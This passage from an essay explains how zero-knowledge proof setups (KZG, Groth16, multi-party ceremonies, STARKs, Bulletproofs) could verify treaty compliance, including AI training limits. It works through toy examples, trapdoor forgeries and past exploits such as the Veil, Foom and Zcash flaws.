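PLONK usually relies on the KZG scheme, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (2010) introduced the scheme, which lets a prover commit to an entire polynomial with one group element and later prove its value at any chosen point. A state could use this for a warhead declaration by choosing a polynomial f where f(1) is the number of warheads at site 1, f(2) is the number at site 2, and so on.

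The earlier toy group, the powers of 2 modulo 23 with exponents modulo 11, works here too. Let τ = 5. The setup publishes 2 raised to the powers 1, τ and τ², which gives 2, 9 and 8. Suppose the state's polynomial is f(X) = X² + 1. The state does not know τ, but it can compute its commitment by multiplying the published numbers for X² and 1, which gives 8 × 2 = 16. This equals 2 raised to the power f(τ), because f(5) = 26, which is 4 modulo 11, and 2⁴ = 16.

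Inspectors now ask about site 2, where f(2) = 5. If f(z) = y, then f(X) − y is divisible by X − z. Here, the quotient is (X² + 1 − 5) ÷ (X − 2) = X + 2. The state commits to this quotient in the same way, by computing 9 × 2² = 36 ≡ 13 (mod 23), and sends 13 as the proof.

The verifier must check that f(τ) − y = q(τ) × (τ − z), where q is the quotient, using values hidden in exponents. It uses a *pairing*, an operation on certain elliptic curves that multiplies two hidden exponents and gives the product in another hidden form. Numbers modulo 23 have no useful pairing, but the exponents here are small enough to check directly. The left side is 4 − 5 = −1, or 10 modulo 11. The right side is 7 × 3 = 21, which is also 10 modulo 11, so the proof passes.

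### The forgery

A state that knows τ can forge a proof without a real quotient. To forge a proof that f(2) = 9, it solves 4 − 9 = q × 3 modulo 11 for q. The left side is −5, which equals 6 modulo 11, so q = 2. The state sends 2² = 4 as its proof.

| | True value | False value |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 16 | 16 |
| Claimed value at site 2 | 5 | 9 |
| f(τ) − y, modulo 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Quotient at τ | 7 | 2 |
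| Quotient × (τ − z), modulo 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Proof sent | 13 | 4 |

Every value from 0 to 10 has exactly one quotient that passes. A state that wanted to report a single warhead would use the quotient 1.

The forged proof is identical to one an honest state could send. Suppose another state had honestly chosen the polynomial 2X + 5. Its value at τ is 15, or 4 modulo 11, so the commitment is again 16. Its value at 2 is 9, and (2X + 5 − 9) ÷ (X − 2) is exactly 2. This honest state would send the same commitment, value and proof, so nobody could tell the two states apart by examining the messages.

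Forging a Groth16 proof is equally simple. If a, b and c are the hidden exponents of the proof's three points, the verifier checks that ab = αβ + xγ + cδ, where α, β, γ and δ are further secret numbers from the setup and x encodes the public part of the statement. Someone who knows all the secrets can pick a and b at random and solve for c. An honest prover also ends up with random a and b, because it adds fresh random numbers to them, and with the only c that fits.

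zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces the failures of two blockchain services in early 2026 to one skipped setup command. The software starts with γ and δ both equal to 1, and neither operator ran the command that randomizes δ. Anyone could then forge a proof by copying the published points for α and β as its first two parts and choosing the third to cancel the public statement. An attacker used 29 forged proofs to take the whole balance, 2.9 ether, from a payment pool called Veil. At Foom, a lottery, well-meaning hackers removed about $1.4 million before a thief could. Rekt's *DEFAULT SETTINGS* (2026) puts the amount at $2.26 million and counts it as a loss. An inspector could have found the fault by comparing γ and δ in the verification key.

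The empty accounts revealed these forgeries. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses proofs to hide payments, had a flaw that could be exploited without leaving such a sign. According to NIST, Zcash's key generation had produced extra elements that let a cheating prover turn a proof of one statement into an accepted proof of another. An engineer at the company behind Zcash found the flaw in March 2018, and an upgrade fixed it that October. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2019), the company acknowledged that an attacker could have created coins undetected before the fix. zkSecurity notes that nobody knows whether anyone did.

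### Which guarantees survive malicious parameters

After the Dual EC revelations, cryptographers asked how much of a proof system's security could survive if an adversary chose its parameters. *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS* (Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro, 2016) defined two relevant guarantees. A system has *subversion soundness* if even someone who chooses the parameters cannot produce an accepted proof of a false statement. It has *subversion zero knowledge* if honest proofs reveal nothing except that the statement is true, even to the party that made the parameters.

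They proved that no useful system can combine subversion soundness with even ordinary zero knowledge. The argument starts from the definition of zero knowledge. Cryptographers show that a proof reveals nothing by describing a *simulator*, a procedure that makes parameters with a trapdoor and uses the trapdoor to produce convincing proofs without the secret data. The simulator's parameters and proofs must be indistinguishable from real ones.

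Suppose a system had both properties, and a verifier wanted to know whether a training run had stayed under the limit. The verifier could run the simulator itself on the statement that it had. If the statement is true, the simulated proof must pass, or it could be told apart from a real one. If the statement is false, the simulated proof must fail, because otherwise someone could use the simulator to make parameters and prove a false statement under them, which subversion soundness forbids. The verifier could therefore learn whether the statement is true without the prover, so the two properties can coexist only for statements that need no proof.

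The theorem applies to single-message proofs whose parameters an adversary may choose. It does not cover live exchanges such as the coin game, or systems that derive everything from a public hash function and whose security proofs treat that function as truly random. Within the theorem's scope, Bellare and colleagues worked out which combinations are possible. Some of these use a weaker form of secrecy called *witness indistinguishability*, which means that if several sets of secret data would make the statement true, the proof does not reveal which one the prover used.

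| With honest parameters | Also with malicious parameters | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness, zero knowledge | Soundness | No |
| Soundness, zero knowledge | Zero knowledge | Yes, under a strong assumption |
| Soundness, witness indistinguishability | Both | Yes, under a standard assumption |
| Soundness, zero knowledge | Witness indistinguishability | Yes, if ordinary zero-knowledge proofs of this kind exist |

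Witness indistinguishability offers little protection when only one set of data fits the statement. A Sudoku puzzle has one solution, so a proof could reveal the whole solution and still be witness indistinguishable. A state that has already committed to one set of training records is in much the same position.

The second row is the promising one for a treaty. If the verifier makes the parameters, it can rely on soundness, and subversion zero knowledge protects the prover's secrets.

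### A Sudoku buyer who could cheat

Programmers had already let the verifier make the parameters, for a much smaller purpose. In 2011 Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed a way to sell information to a stranger. The seller encrypts the solution to a puzzle and proves that the ciphertext contains a correct solution. The buyer then posts a payment that the seller can collect only by revealing the key. In 2016 Sean Bowe and Maxwell built a version for Sudoku, using a proof system related to Groth16. The buyer made the parameters because the proof had to convince only the buyer.

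That February someone asked on a Bitcoin mailing list whether the buyer could extract anything from the proof. Maxwell (2016), in *The first successful Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payment*, answered that, barring implementation faults, the secrecy did not depend on the buyer's computing power. The implementation did have a fault. Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues, in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* (2017), wrote a malicious buyer program that learned the value of a Sudoku cell from the unmodified seller software without paying. The seller's program assumed that the parameters had the right structure and, as Electric Coin Co.'s *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited* acknowledged, did not check that certain elements were non-zero. Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017) stresses that Maxwell's idea survived and that the error was trusting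 the buyer's setup.

The toy parameters show how such a leak can work. Suppose the verifier sends 2, 9 and 16 instead of the correct 2, 9 and 8. The state with the polynomial X² + 1 computes its commitment as 16 × 2 = 32, or 9 modulo 23. Its proof for site 2 is still 13, but the check fails because the commitment's exponent is now 5, and 5 − 5 is 0 rather than the required 10. A state with the polynomial 2X + 5 never uses the third number, so its proof passes. The verifier therefore learns whether the coefficient of X² is zero. A state that tested its proof before sending it would notice the problem, but refusing to send it would reveal the same fact.

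Campanelli and colleagues suggested a few quick checks as one remedy. Fuchsbauer (2019), in *WI is Not Enough*, showed that these were inadequate, because a buyer could alter a single element of the parameters so that the proof passed only if one secret value was zero. The seller therefore has to check every element. In the Sudoku program this took more than an hour, compared with about a minute for the original unsafe exchange. The delay is a serious drawback when selling puzzle solutions, but not in a treaty, where the prover checks each set of parameters only once.

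### How a prover checks the parameters

Fuchsbauer's *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* (2018) had already worked out the full checks for five systems, including Groth16. The prover first confirms that none of the secret numbers is zero, then uses pairings to check that each published power of τ follows from the one before. The toy parameters 2, 9 and 8 have exponents 1, 5 and 3, and they pass because 5 × 5 = 25, which leaves 3 modulo 11. The altered set ends in 4 instead of 8, so it fails. The remaining elements must agree with these powers and with α, β, γ and δ. Groth16's parameters already contain everything the prover needs for the checks, but the system in the Sudoku program needed four more elements.

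The checks do not show whether the verifier kept τ, but the prover's secrecy does not depend on that. Fuchsbauer argues that nobody can produce correctly matched powers without knowing τ. A verifier whose parameters pass must therefore know τ, the trapdoor that destroys soundness, and could use it to forge a proof that looks exactly like the one the prover is about to send. The real proof therefore gives the verifier nothing it could not have made itself.

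This argument depends on a knowledge assumption, which is stronger than assuming that a problem is hard to solve. Fuchsbauer proved that the assumption holds against attackers who use only the general operations of the group and no special features of the curve. He and Bellare and colleagues think some assumption of this type is probably unavoidable. Part of the protection does not depend on this assumption. Once the parameters have passed the check, any two sets of secret data that satisfy the statement produce exactly the same distribution of proofs, so no amount of computing power can tell from a proof which set was used.

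Treaty drafters would have to respect two limits of these results. The results do not cover PLONK, which appeared a year later, and they assume an honestly chosen curve. A verifier who could choose the curve as well as τ might hide the trapdoor in the curve, like the hidden structure in a rigged prime. Bellare and colleagues address this by generating the group with a fixed, public, deterministic procedure that each side can rerun.

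### One setup for each direction

Suppose China has to prove to the United States that a training run stayed under an agreed limit. The Americans choose the secret numbers, including τ, and send the parameters. The Chinese check the parameters, commit to their data and return a proof. The Chinese cannot forge a proof because they do not know τ. The Americans can, but they would only be deceiving themselves, so neither side has to convince the other that τ has been deleted.

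The reverse inspection needs its own parameters, which the Chinese make and the Americans check. If both countries used the American set, the United States could forge proofs of its own compliance. Equipment on each side must therefore reject proofs made under the wrong set. Groth16 would also need a new setup whenever the statement being proved changed, for instance if negotiators revised how operations are counted. A *universal* setup, such as PLONK's, works for any statement up to a maximum size.

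The parameters for a Groth16 statement with a billion multiplications take up at least 190 gigabytes on a widely used curve, based on Wang and colleagues' count of the elements in the parameters. Two governments can manage that much data.

Theft is a greater danger. If Chinese intelligence obtained the American τ, the Americans could not trust any later Chinese proof, and they could not detect the theft from the proofs themselves. They can limit the danger by destroying τ as soon as they have made the parameters, since neither proving nor checking needs it afterwards. They have every reason to do so, and nobody else needs to be convinced that they did. A thief would then have to steal τ during the setup. But if the random number generator used there had a trapdoor like the one suspected in Dual EC, a rival who knew the trapdoor might compute τ without stealing anything. A large quantum computer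 could also recover τ from the published parameters. If τ is stolen, proofs that the Americans can show they received before the theft remain good evidence, and they can issue new parameters for later inspections.

The arrangement also gives the Americans evidence that they cannot use to convince others. If they showed a Chinese proof to Japan, the Japanese would have to consider that the Americans, who know τ, might have forged it. The Americans could also open a Chinese commitment to a false value and accuse China of a violation, just as the toy forgery opens 16 as 9 warheads. China can guard against this by signing every proof it sends. But a signature shows only who sent the proof, so Japan would still have to trust that China had not obtained τ, by theft or with American help. A state that wants its disclosures to stay between two governments might welcome this, but neither side could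 settle a public dispute by producing the proofs.

### Why this does not extend to many states

In a treaty with many members, allies might help each other cheat, so each state would want parameters it had made itself. With 30 members, every state would have to check the other 29 sets of parameters and prove each statement 29 times, for a total of 870 proofs in each round. Proving 100,000 fine-tuning steps, estimated above at 288 processor-days, would take about 23 processor-years for 29 verifiers. Bellare and colleagues made the same objection to individual parameters in other applications, where such parameters enlarge the keys and complicate the system.

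An international inspectorate could reduce the 30 sets to one by making the parameters for everybody. Each state would then prove each statement once. But any government that stole τ, or got it from an official, could forge any proof it liked. An accused state could dismiss a finding against it as a forgery by whoever held τ. Members already accept the reports of inspectors whose work they cannot repeat, so some treaties might tolerate this. But members would lose the main advantage of a mathematical proof, which is that each of them can check it without trusting the inspectorate.

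Such treaties need either parameters for which no single government or official has ever known τ, or a proof system that has no τ. Several parties can generate τ jointly without any of them learning it. Bellare and colleagues were sceptical of this approach in 2016, because the Snowden documents had shown companies cooperating with the NSA, willingly or under court order. They asked which parties would take part and why anybody should trust them.

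## Ceremonies in which several parties make the parameters

In a ceremony, each party multiplies its own secret number into τ, so nobody can know τ unless all of them pool their secrets. A treaty with 30 members would then need one set of parameters and, in each round, 30 proofs instead of 870. The proofs would also convince outsiders. Rival governments may be easier to trust than the companies that worried Bellare and colleagues, since each government would lose if the others could forge proofs.

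### Three states make one τ

The toy parameters from the last section, 2 raised to the powers 1, τ and τ² modulo 23, can illustrate a whole ceremony. They start at 2, 2 and 2, the values for τ = 1. Each state in turn receives the current values and picks a secret s. It raises the second value to the power s and the third to the power s², then publishes the results and destroys s.

| Turn | Secret | Values published | τ so far, modulo 11 |
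|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| United States | 3 | 2, 8, 6 | 3 |
| China | 5 | 2, 16, 9 | 15 = 4 |
| Japan | 4 | 2, 9, 8 | 16 = 5 |

The final τ is 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, or 5 modulo 11, and the final values are the 2, 9 and 8 used in the last section.

Suppose the United States and Japan collude. They know that their secrets multiply to 12, which is 1 modulo 11, so τ must equal China's secret. They can also see that China turned 8 into 16. To find China's secret, they have to solve 8ˢ = 16 modulo 23, a discrete logarithm that would be infeasible to compute at realistic sizes. If China has destroyed its secret, 5, nobody can recover τ by combining the remaining secrets.

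The states must also prove that they followed the rules. Otherwise Japan could ignore the values it received and publish 2, 4 and 16, which are well-formed parameters for τ = 2, and Japan would know the trapdoor. *Snarky Ceremonies*, by Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, describes the proof that prevents this. On its turn, China, whose secret is 5, also publishes 2⁵ = 9. A hash function then supplies a random element of the group, say 3, and China publishes 3⁵ = 13. Using pairings, anyone can check that the same hidden exponent leads from 2 to 9, from 3 to 13, and from the old value 8 to the new value 16. Nobody chose the 3 or knows which power of 2 it is, so the only known way to produce the 13 is to know the secret 5. To cheat, Japan would need the exponent that leads from 16 to 4, and finding it would mean computing another discrete logarithm.

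The remaining checks are the same ones a prover makes on any set of parameters. The powers must match, and no secret may be 0. In a ceremony, a secret of 0 would erase every earlier contribution.

Checking can be slow. Baghery (2025) notes in *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* that the designers of the standard protocol estimated that checking one update of parameters for about two million multiplications would take 55 minutes. They left the job to the coordinator and any volunteers. Kohlweiss and colleagues point out that a participating state that trusts its own contribution needs to check only the chain of updates that begins there.

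Parameters that pass these checks protect the provers' secrets even if every participant colluded. *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK* (Bowe, Gabizon and Green, 2017) showed this for the protocol that Zcash used.

### The random beacon

The last participant sees the other contributions before choosing its own. It cannot pick τ, but it can try one secret after another until the published values have a property it wants, such as a first bit of 0. The earliest ceremonies prevented this by making everyone commit to their secrets before the first turn. According to Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*, every participant then had to stay available until the end, and the ceremony failed if one dropped out.

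In 2017 Sean Bowe, Ariel Gabizon and Ian Miers replaced the commitments with a *random beacon*, a public random value that nobody can know before a set time. The coordinator multiplies it in as the last contribution. *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* (Bottinelli, 2020) describes a Zcash ceremony whose organisers picked a future Bitcoin block and, once it existed, hashed its identifier 2⁴² times (about four trillion).

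Wang and colleagues write that a sound beacon keeps the protocol secure even if every participant is malicious. The beacon does prevent participants from biasing the parameters, but it does not hide the trapdoor from them if they all collude. In the toy example, a beacon value of 2 would change τ from 5 to 10, but three colluding states that knew the 5 could also double it and learn the new τ.

Kohlweiss and colleagues proved that Groth16 does not need a beacon, because the slight bias the last participant can introduce does not help that participant forge proofs. They also found that the original security analysis had not considered an attacker who exploits other participants' contributions, and they proved security against that attacker. Their proof assumes that attackers use only the general operations of the group and that the hash function behaves like a random function. Negotiators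 might still want public randomness for choosing inspection sites, but they would not have to agree on a source of it before making the parameters.

### A second phase for each statement

PLONK needs only the powers of τ. Groth16 also needs elements that depend on the statement, so its ceremony has two phases. The first produces the powers of τ and the same powers multiplied by each of the secrets α and β. Anyone can then combine these values into the elements for a particular statement, just as a state combined 8 and 2 into a commitment to X² + 1. In the second phase, the participants take turns again. Each multiplies the secret δ by a fresh number of its own and divides the statement's elements by that number.

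Kohlweiss and colleagues require at least one honest participant in each phase. Someone who learned only δ could copy the published points for α and β into a proof, as the thief at Veil did, and divide the negated public statement by δ to get the proof's third part. If a treaty's members revised how they count training operations, they could keep the first phase but would have to repeat the second. Wang and colleagues report that the second phase runs about four times as fast as the first and transfers about a third as much data.

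The thefts from Veil and the rescue of Foom's funds in early 2026 were possible because the second phase had no participants. zkSecurity calls them the first known exploits of zero-knowledge proof systems in live use. Since June 2025, Foom had offered about $500,000 to anyone who could break its system, but the flaw remained until a few days after the attack on Veil.

Auditors could easily have missed it. zkSecurity admits that its clients often leave the deployment out of an audit and do not share it, so this could have happened to a project it had reviewed. After the attacks, the security firm Dedaub scanned many blockchains and found no other vulnerable system of this kind with significant recent activity or money in it. A developer has since proposed on GitHub (2026) that the setup software reject any key in which γ equals δ. Treaty inspectors would need to check the key installed in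 the working equipment, as well as the ceremony that was supposed to produce it.

### Parameters that a later member can update

PLONK's parameters have no second phase, so new parties can contribute at any time. Cryptographers call such parameters *updatable*. Suppose India joins the treaty ten years later and contributes the secret 7. It raises 9 to the power 7 and 8 to the power 49, which gives 4 and 16, the parameters for τ = 5 × 7 = 35, or 2 modulo 11. From then on, India can rely on its own contribution even if all the founding members colluded.

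The update does not protect India against older forgeries, and commitments made under the original parameters do not match the new ones. The commitment to X² + 1, for example, changes from 16 to 16 × 2 = 32, or 9 modulo 23. Every state would have to commit again to the declarations it had already sealed and prove that the old and new commitments contain the same data. India would have to trust the founders about what the old commitments contained. With Groth16, India would have to contribute to both phases, so the members would also have to repeat the second phase for every statement in use.

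*Perpetual Powers of Tau*, an open-ended ceremony that began in 2019, shows that parties can contribute to parameters over years. It supports statements with up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) constraints. Wang and colleagues count 80 contributions, each taking about 24 hours and involving 97 gigabytes of data. More than a dozen projects took the values from after the 54th contribution and added their own second phase.

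### The ceremonies on record

Wang and colleagues list more than 40 ceremonies, all run for blockchain projects. Some were small. DeGate had five contributions in its second phase and Hermez had six. The best documented are those of Zcash and Ethereum. The last column below gives Wang and colleagues' figures for one participant.

| Ceremony | Dates | Contributions | Time and data |
|---|---|---|---|
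| Zcash, original | October 2016 | 6 | 2 days, 7 GB |
| Powers of Tau | November 2017 to April 2018 | 87 | 2.5 hours, 1.1 GB |
| Zcash Sapling, second phase | May to August 2018 | over 90 | 40 minutes, 741 MB |
| Ethereum | January to August 2023 | 141,416 | 3 minutes, 7.2 MB |

Zooko Wilcox, the head of the company behind Zcash, took part in the 2016 ceremony and chose the other five participants. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* describes the precautions. Each participant bought a new computer, removed its wireless hardware before switching it on and never connected it to a network. Participants used write-once DVDs to move data between this machine and a second one that was connected to a network. Any malicious data an attacker sent to the isolated machine would have stayed on the disc as evidence. The organisers also published a chain of hashes of all the messages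 and timestamped it in the Bitcoin blockchain.

Wilcox kept the date, the software and the names of three participants secret until the ceremony was over. One was a consultant from the security firm NCC Group, which also tried to break into a duplicate machine. Another was Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had criticised the plan. He ran his computer in a foil-lined box while driving across British Columbia, then burned it with a propane torch. Locke (2022) reported in *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man involved in the creation* that the third was Edward Snowden.

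The later Powers of Tau ceremony let people come and go, so it attracted a wider range of participants and equipment. Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* recounts that Andrew Miller and Ryan Pierce took radioactive material up in a plane and used it to generate their random numbers. The material was graphite from the Chernobyl reactor, according to CoinDesk's *Latest Zcash Ceremony Used Chernobyl Waste* (2018). Filippo Valsorda took a more useful precaution by writing an independent version of the software, which several participants used, according to *Conclusion of the Powers of Tau Ceremony* (Bowe and Davies, 2018).

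Ethereum's ceremony ran for 208 days and produced KZG parameters. According to the Ethereum Foundation (2024), participants signed in with a GitHub account or an Ethereum address that had already made some transactions. They could choose between ten versions of the software, and outside firms carried out two audits. Fourteen groups made special contributions, one of them using random numbers from a satellite. The total of 141,416 contributions overstates the number of independent participants, because many came from people using several linked addresses. Repeat contributions do no harm, but they give an outsider no more assurance than a single contribution from the same person.

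### The Zcash flaw that honest participants could not prevent

In 2018, Ariel Gabizon found surplus elements in Zcash's parameters that came from the academic paper describing its proof system. The six participants in the 2016 ceremony had computed these elements correctly, and the organisers had published them with the rest of the ceremony's record. Anyone who had that record could forge proofs without knowing τ, as Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019) explains.

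A simplified version of the forgery works in the toy group. Suppose a state must prove how many units of computation a training run used. The verifier represents n units as 8ⁿ. The state adds an element a that represents its hidden data, and an element b that must equal a raised to a secret power, here 6. The parameters contain sixth powers only for the elements that encode hidden data, so the state should be unable to put any part of the public number into a.

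An honest proof for 9 units has a = 16 and b = 4. The verifier multiplies 8⁹ by 16 and gets 6 modulo 23, which the rest of the proof matches. Now suppose the parameters also include 13, the sixth power of 8, by mistake. To claim only 5 units, the state multiplies a by 8⁴ and b by 13⁴:

- The new a is 16 × 8⁴ = 9 modulo 23.
- The new b is 4 × 13⁴ = 3 modulo 23, which is the correct sixth power of 9.
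- The verifier computes 8⁵ × 9 and gets 6 again, so the rest of the proof still fits.

The state has turned a true proof of 9 units into an accepted proof of 5, without knowing the secret power.

A larger ceremony would have had the same flaw, and so would one whose participants wrote their own software from the same paper. To prevent such an error, each state's cryptographers would have to work out independently which elements the parameters should contain and why, and reject any others.

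The repair depended on secrecy. Fortune (2019) reports that only four insiders knew of the flaw when they slipped the fix into the October 2018 upgrade. Meanwhile, according to Wang and colleagues, the developers quietly removed the published record, though they could not retrieve copies others had downloaded. They disclosed the flaw to the public in February 2019. A state that found a surplus element in treaty parameters could also keep the discovery secret and use the element.

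Zcash later stopped using trusted setups but remained vulnerable to counterfeiting. The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* reports on a flaw that was present from May 2022 until it was repaired on 1 June 2026. The statement being proved lacked a constraint, so the system accepted false inputs to one of its calculations. With help from the AI model Opus 4.8, the researcher wrote a working exploit and tested it on a private copy of the network.

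### A state that took part

A participating state does not have to trust any other government about the trapdoor. It can check that the final parameters include its contribution, as participants in the Sapling ceremony could by comparing a hash. If they do, the trapdoor is safe as long as the state's own secret was unpredictable and nobody copied it.

Either condition can fail without any visible sign. A random number generator like Dual EC could let a rival predict the secret. Bottinelli warns that programs often leave secrets in memory after they finish. A command to erase them may not work, because the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, can delete the command as useless. Destroying the memory chips afterwards solves that problem but does not prevent a leak during the computation. In 2014 Eran Tromer and his colleagues recovered a decryption key from the sound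 of a laptop ten metres away, as he told IEEE Spectrum for *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*.

Shared software can compromise all the participants at once. In *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, Todd describes the 2016 ceremony as a single point of failure because all six participants started their computers from the same software image. The image contained hundreds of megabytes of programs that nobody could realistically inspect, and a compiler released the day before. Todd said he did not know what his own machine had computed. He also thought the Chernobyl graphite was irrelevant, since what mattered was the computer that processed the readings. Before Zcash launched, the blog okTurtles had made a similar objection and added that a back door in the processors could compromise everyone.

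Governments can answer most of this criticism better than six volunteers could. Each can write its own software from the public formulas, and it does not have to show that software to anyone, because the published proofs establish that its update was correct. It can also contribute several times, using different teams, processors and sources of randomness, and only one of its secrets has to stay secret. A government that lacks the expertise to write its own software and runs an ally's program has in effect stayed out of the ceremony, because it is trusting the ally.

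### A state that stayed out

An outside state has to believe that at least one participant destroyed its secret before anyone copied it. No record can prove this. In Electric Coin Company's account, Wilcox acknowledged that the six participants could have staged the event, including the video, as a "stage-magic trick" and kept copies of their secrets. He had chosen people he trusted, but conceded that those who did not know them might need more assurance.

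Rivalry between the participants is better evidence that they kept their secrets from each other than their number is. If the United States and China both contribute, each risks a lot by giving its secret to the other, which could then forge proofs too. But rivals might still both want to deceive third parties. For example, two nuclear powers that had promised non-nuclear states to dismantle warheads could agree to forge proofs of each other's progress. A non-nuclear state should therefore contribute to the parameters itself, or at least seek a contribution from a state that shares its interest in disarmament.

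Espionage could have the same effect as collusion. A single government would have to steal the secrets of all the other participants, including its rivals, before those secrets were destroyed in order to reconstruct τ. This is much harder than stealing one τ from an international inspectorate, unless the participants' machines share a weakness.

### Running, witnessing and archiving a treaty ceremony

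A coordinator never handles the participants' secrets, but it can leave a state out or delay the process. The Ethereum Foundation explains that, for this reason, one of its two audits checked that the coordinating software did not censor anyone. Wang and colleagues found no ceremony that ran without a central coordinator. A treaty might not need one, because the members could take turns in an agreed order and send their results directly to all the others. If a state missed its turn or published invalid values, the rest could continue from the last valid set.

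A large statement would make this slow. At the pace of *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, parameters for a billion multiplications would take each member about four days, so 30 members would need about four months. This estimate assumes the time grows in proportion to parameter size.

Witnesses can confirm only part of what happens in a ceremony. The *IEEE Spectrum* journalist who sat with Wilcox for the two days in 2016 could confirm that the computer was new and that he burned its memory chips. She could not audit the software, which the company had not yet published. She may also have been a risk. On the first evening, her phone began playing the audio of the participants' video call, which she had not joined. Tests had not found the cause by the time she wrote about it, but Tromer thought it extremely unlikely that a phone could have picked up the secret.

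Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, said that only the secrets themselves should have needed secrecy. States could follow his advice by publishing the formulas, the order of turns and every intermediate value, while keeping foreign visitors away from the machines. Participants would lose nothing if visitors were kept out, since each relies on its own contribution. The only loss to outsiders would be the testimony of witnesses, who could not have seen whether someone had copied the secret beforehand.

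The members would also have to preserve the record, so that a later member could check it and add to it. Wang and colleagues found that many blockchain projects had lost the intermediate values from their ceremonies within a few years, and some had lost even the final results. The complete record of Ethereum's ceremony is only 242 megabytes, small enough for every foreign ministry to keep a copy. The treaty text could include the record's 64-character hash, so that anyone could later confirm that a copy was genuine.

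## Proof systems that need no secret setup

A *transparent setup* uses only public randomness, so there is no secret number τ for a participant to keep or a spy to copy. Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues call a proof system transparent if everything the verifier sends is a public random number. A state that joins the treaty after thirty years can check such parameters as well as a founding state can, without having taken part in a ceremony or trusting those who did.

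### A proof made of hashes and spot checks

The best-known transparent systems that should resist quantum computers are *STARKs*, short for scalable transparent arguments of knowledge. In *Scalable, transparent, and post-quantum secure computational integrity*, Ben-Sasson and colleagues used one to let the police prove that a person's profile is absent from a DNA database without revealing the database.

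A STARK starts from a table that records each step of a computation. For example, a computation that begins at 1 and doubles three times gives the table 1, 2, 4, 8. All arithmetic in this example is modulo 17. The prover treats the entries as the values of a polynomial f at the points 1, 4, 16 and 13, which are successive powers of 4. The only polynomial of degree three or less that fits is f(X) = 6X³ + 3X² + X + 8.

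Moving down one row means multiplying the point by 4. The doubling rule therefore requires f(4X) − 2f(X) to be zero at the first three points, so it must be a multiple of (X − 1)(X − 4)(X − 16). Here it is 15 times that product. Similar conditions fix the first and last entries.

The prover now evaluates f at eight new points (3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12 and 14), puts the values in a Merkle tree and sends the top hash. The verifier picks one point at random, say 3. The check also needs the value at 4 × 3 = 12, so the prover opens f(3) = 13 and f(12) = 8. The verifier computes 8 − 2 × 13, which is 16 modulo 17. The product (3 − 1)(3 − 4)(3 − 16) is 9 modulo 17, and 15 × 9 is also 16, so the check passes.

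If a cheating state changes the last entry from 8 to 3, some polynomial still fits the table, but dividing as before now gives 4, 9, 8, 3, 12, 14, 0 and 15 at the eight points. Any constant the state claims as the quotient matches at most one of these values, so a single random check detects the false entry with probability at least 7/8. Because one false entry causes errors at almost every position the verifier might open, the verifier can check a long computation by opening only a few.

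In a realistic proof the quotient is too long to send, so the prover also commits to the quotient's values. The cheating state could then commit to 4, 9, 8 and the rest, which satisfy the equation at every point. But no polynomial of the permitted degree takes those values, and the verifier needs a way to detect this without reading them all.

### Folding a polynomial until nothing is left

The test for low degree is called *FRI*, and the inventors of STARKs published it in 2018. It repeatedly folds a polynomial in half. The example polynomial separates into even and odd powers, f(X) = (3X² + 8) + X(6X² + 1). The verifier sends a random number, say 3. The prover writes Y for X² and combines the two brackets into (3Y + 8) + 3(6Y + 1), which is 4Y + 11 modulo 17. This lowers the degree from three to one. The number of points also falls from eight to four, because 3 and 14 have the same square,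 9, and the others pair up the same way.

The prover commits to the four new values, and the verifier sends another random number, say 2. The second fold turns 4Y + 11 into 11 + 2 × 4 = 19, which is 2 modulo 17. This is a constant, so the prover sends it directly.

The verifier then checks the folding at random places. It opens f(3) = 13 and f(14) = 6. Half their sum is 1, and half their difference divided by 3 is 4, so the folded value at 9 should be 1 + 3 × 4 = 13. The prover's second commitment must open to 13 at that point, and the same calculation one level down must give the final 2. If the original values were far from every low-degree polynomial, a random fold would almost certainly leave them far from all such polynomials, and some of these checks would fail.

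A polynomial with a million coefficients needs about twenty folds. According to a guide on HackerNoon, for a computation of t steps, the prover's work grows roughly as t × log t, while the verifier's grows only roughly as the square of log t.

The opened values depend on the table, so the prover has to add random rows to keep them from revealing anything about it. Not every system does this. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* announced a fast new post-quantum prover and left zero knowledge to a companion paper. Blockchains often need only short proofs of public computations, but treaty verification also requires secrecy.

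In his 2017 slides, *Concretely efficient CI from PCPs*, Ben-Sasson lists only one security assumption for proofs in which the prover and verifier exchange messages live, namely that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. A proof that the prover writes alone requires the stronger assumption that the hash function behaves like a random function. Two rival states would still have to agree on a hash function that neither suspects the other of having weakened.

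### Transparent systems that use discrete logarithms

Bulletproofs, which Benedikt Bünz and colleagues introduced in 2017, are also transparent and much shorter. They use Pedersen commitments with many bases, all derived by hashing public strings so that nobody knows a trapdoor.

Folding is the main idea here as well. Take the earlier commitment to 3 and 4, which was 2³ × 13⁴ = 6 modulo 23, with exponents modulo 11. In that example somebody knew that 13 is 2⁷; deriving the bases by hashing would prevent this. To show that it knows the two numbers, the prover first sends the cross terms 13³ = 12 and 2⁴ = 16. The verifier replies with a random number, say 3. The prover merges its secrets into 3 + 3 × 4 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. Both sides merge the bases into 2³ × 13 = 12. The verifier then checks that 12⁴ equals 6³ × 12 × 16⁹, and accepts because both are 13 modulo 23.

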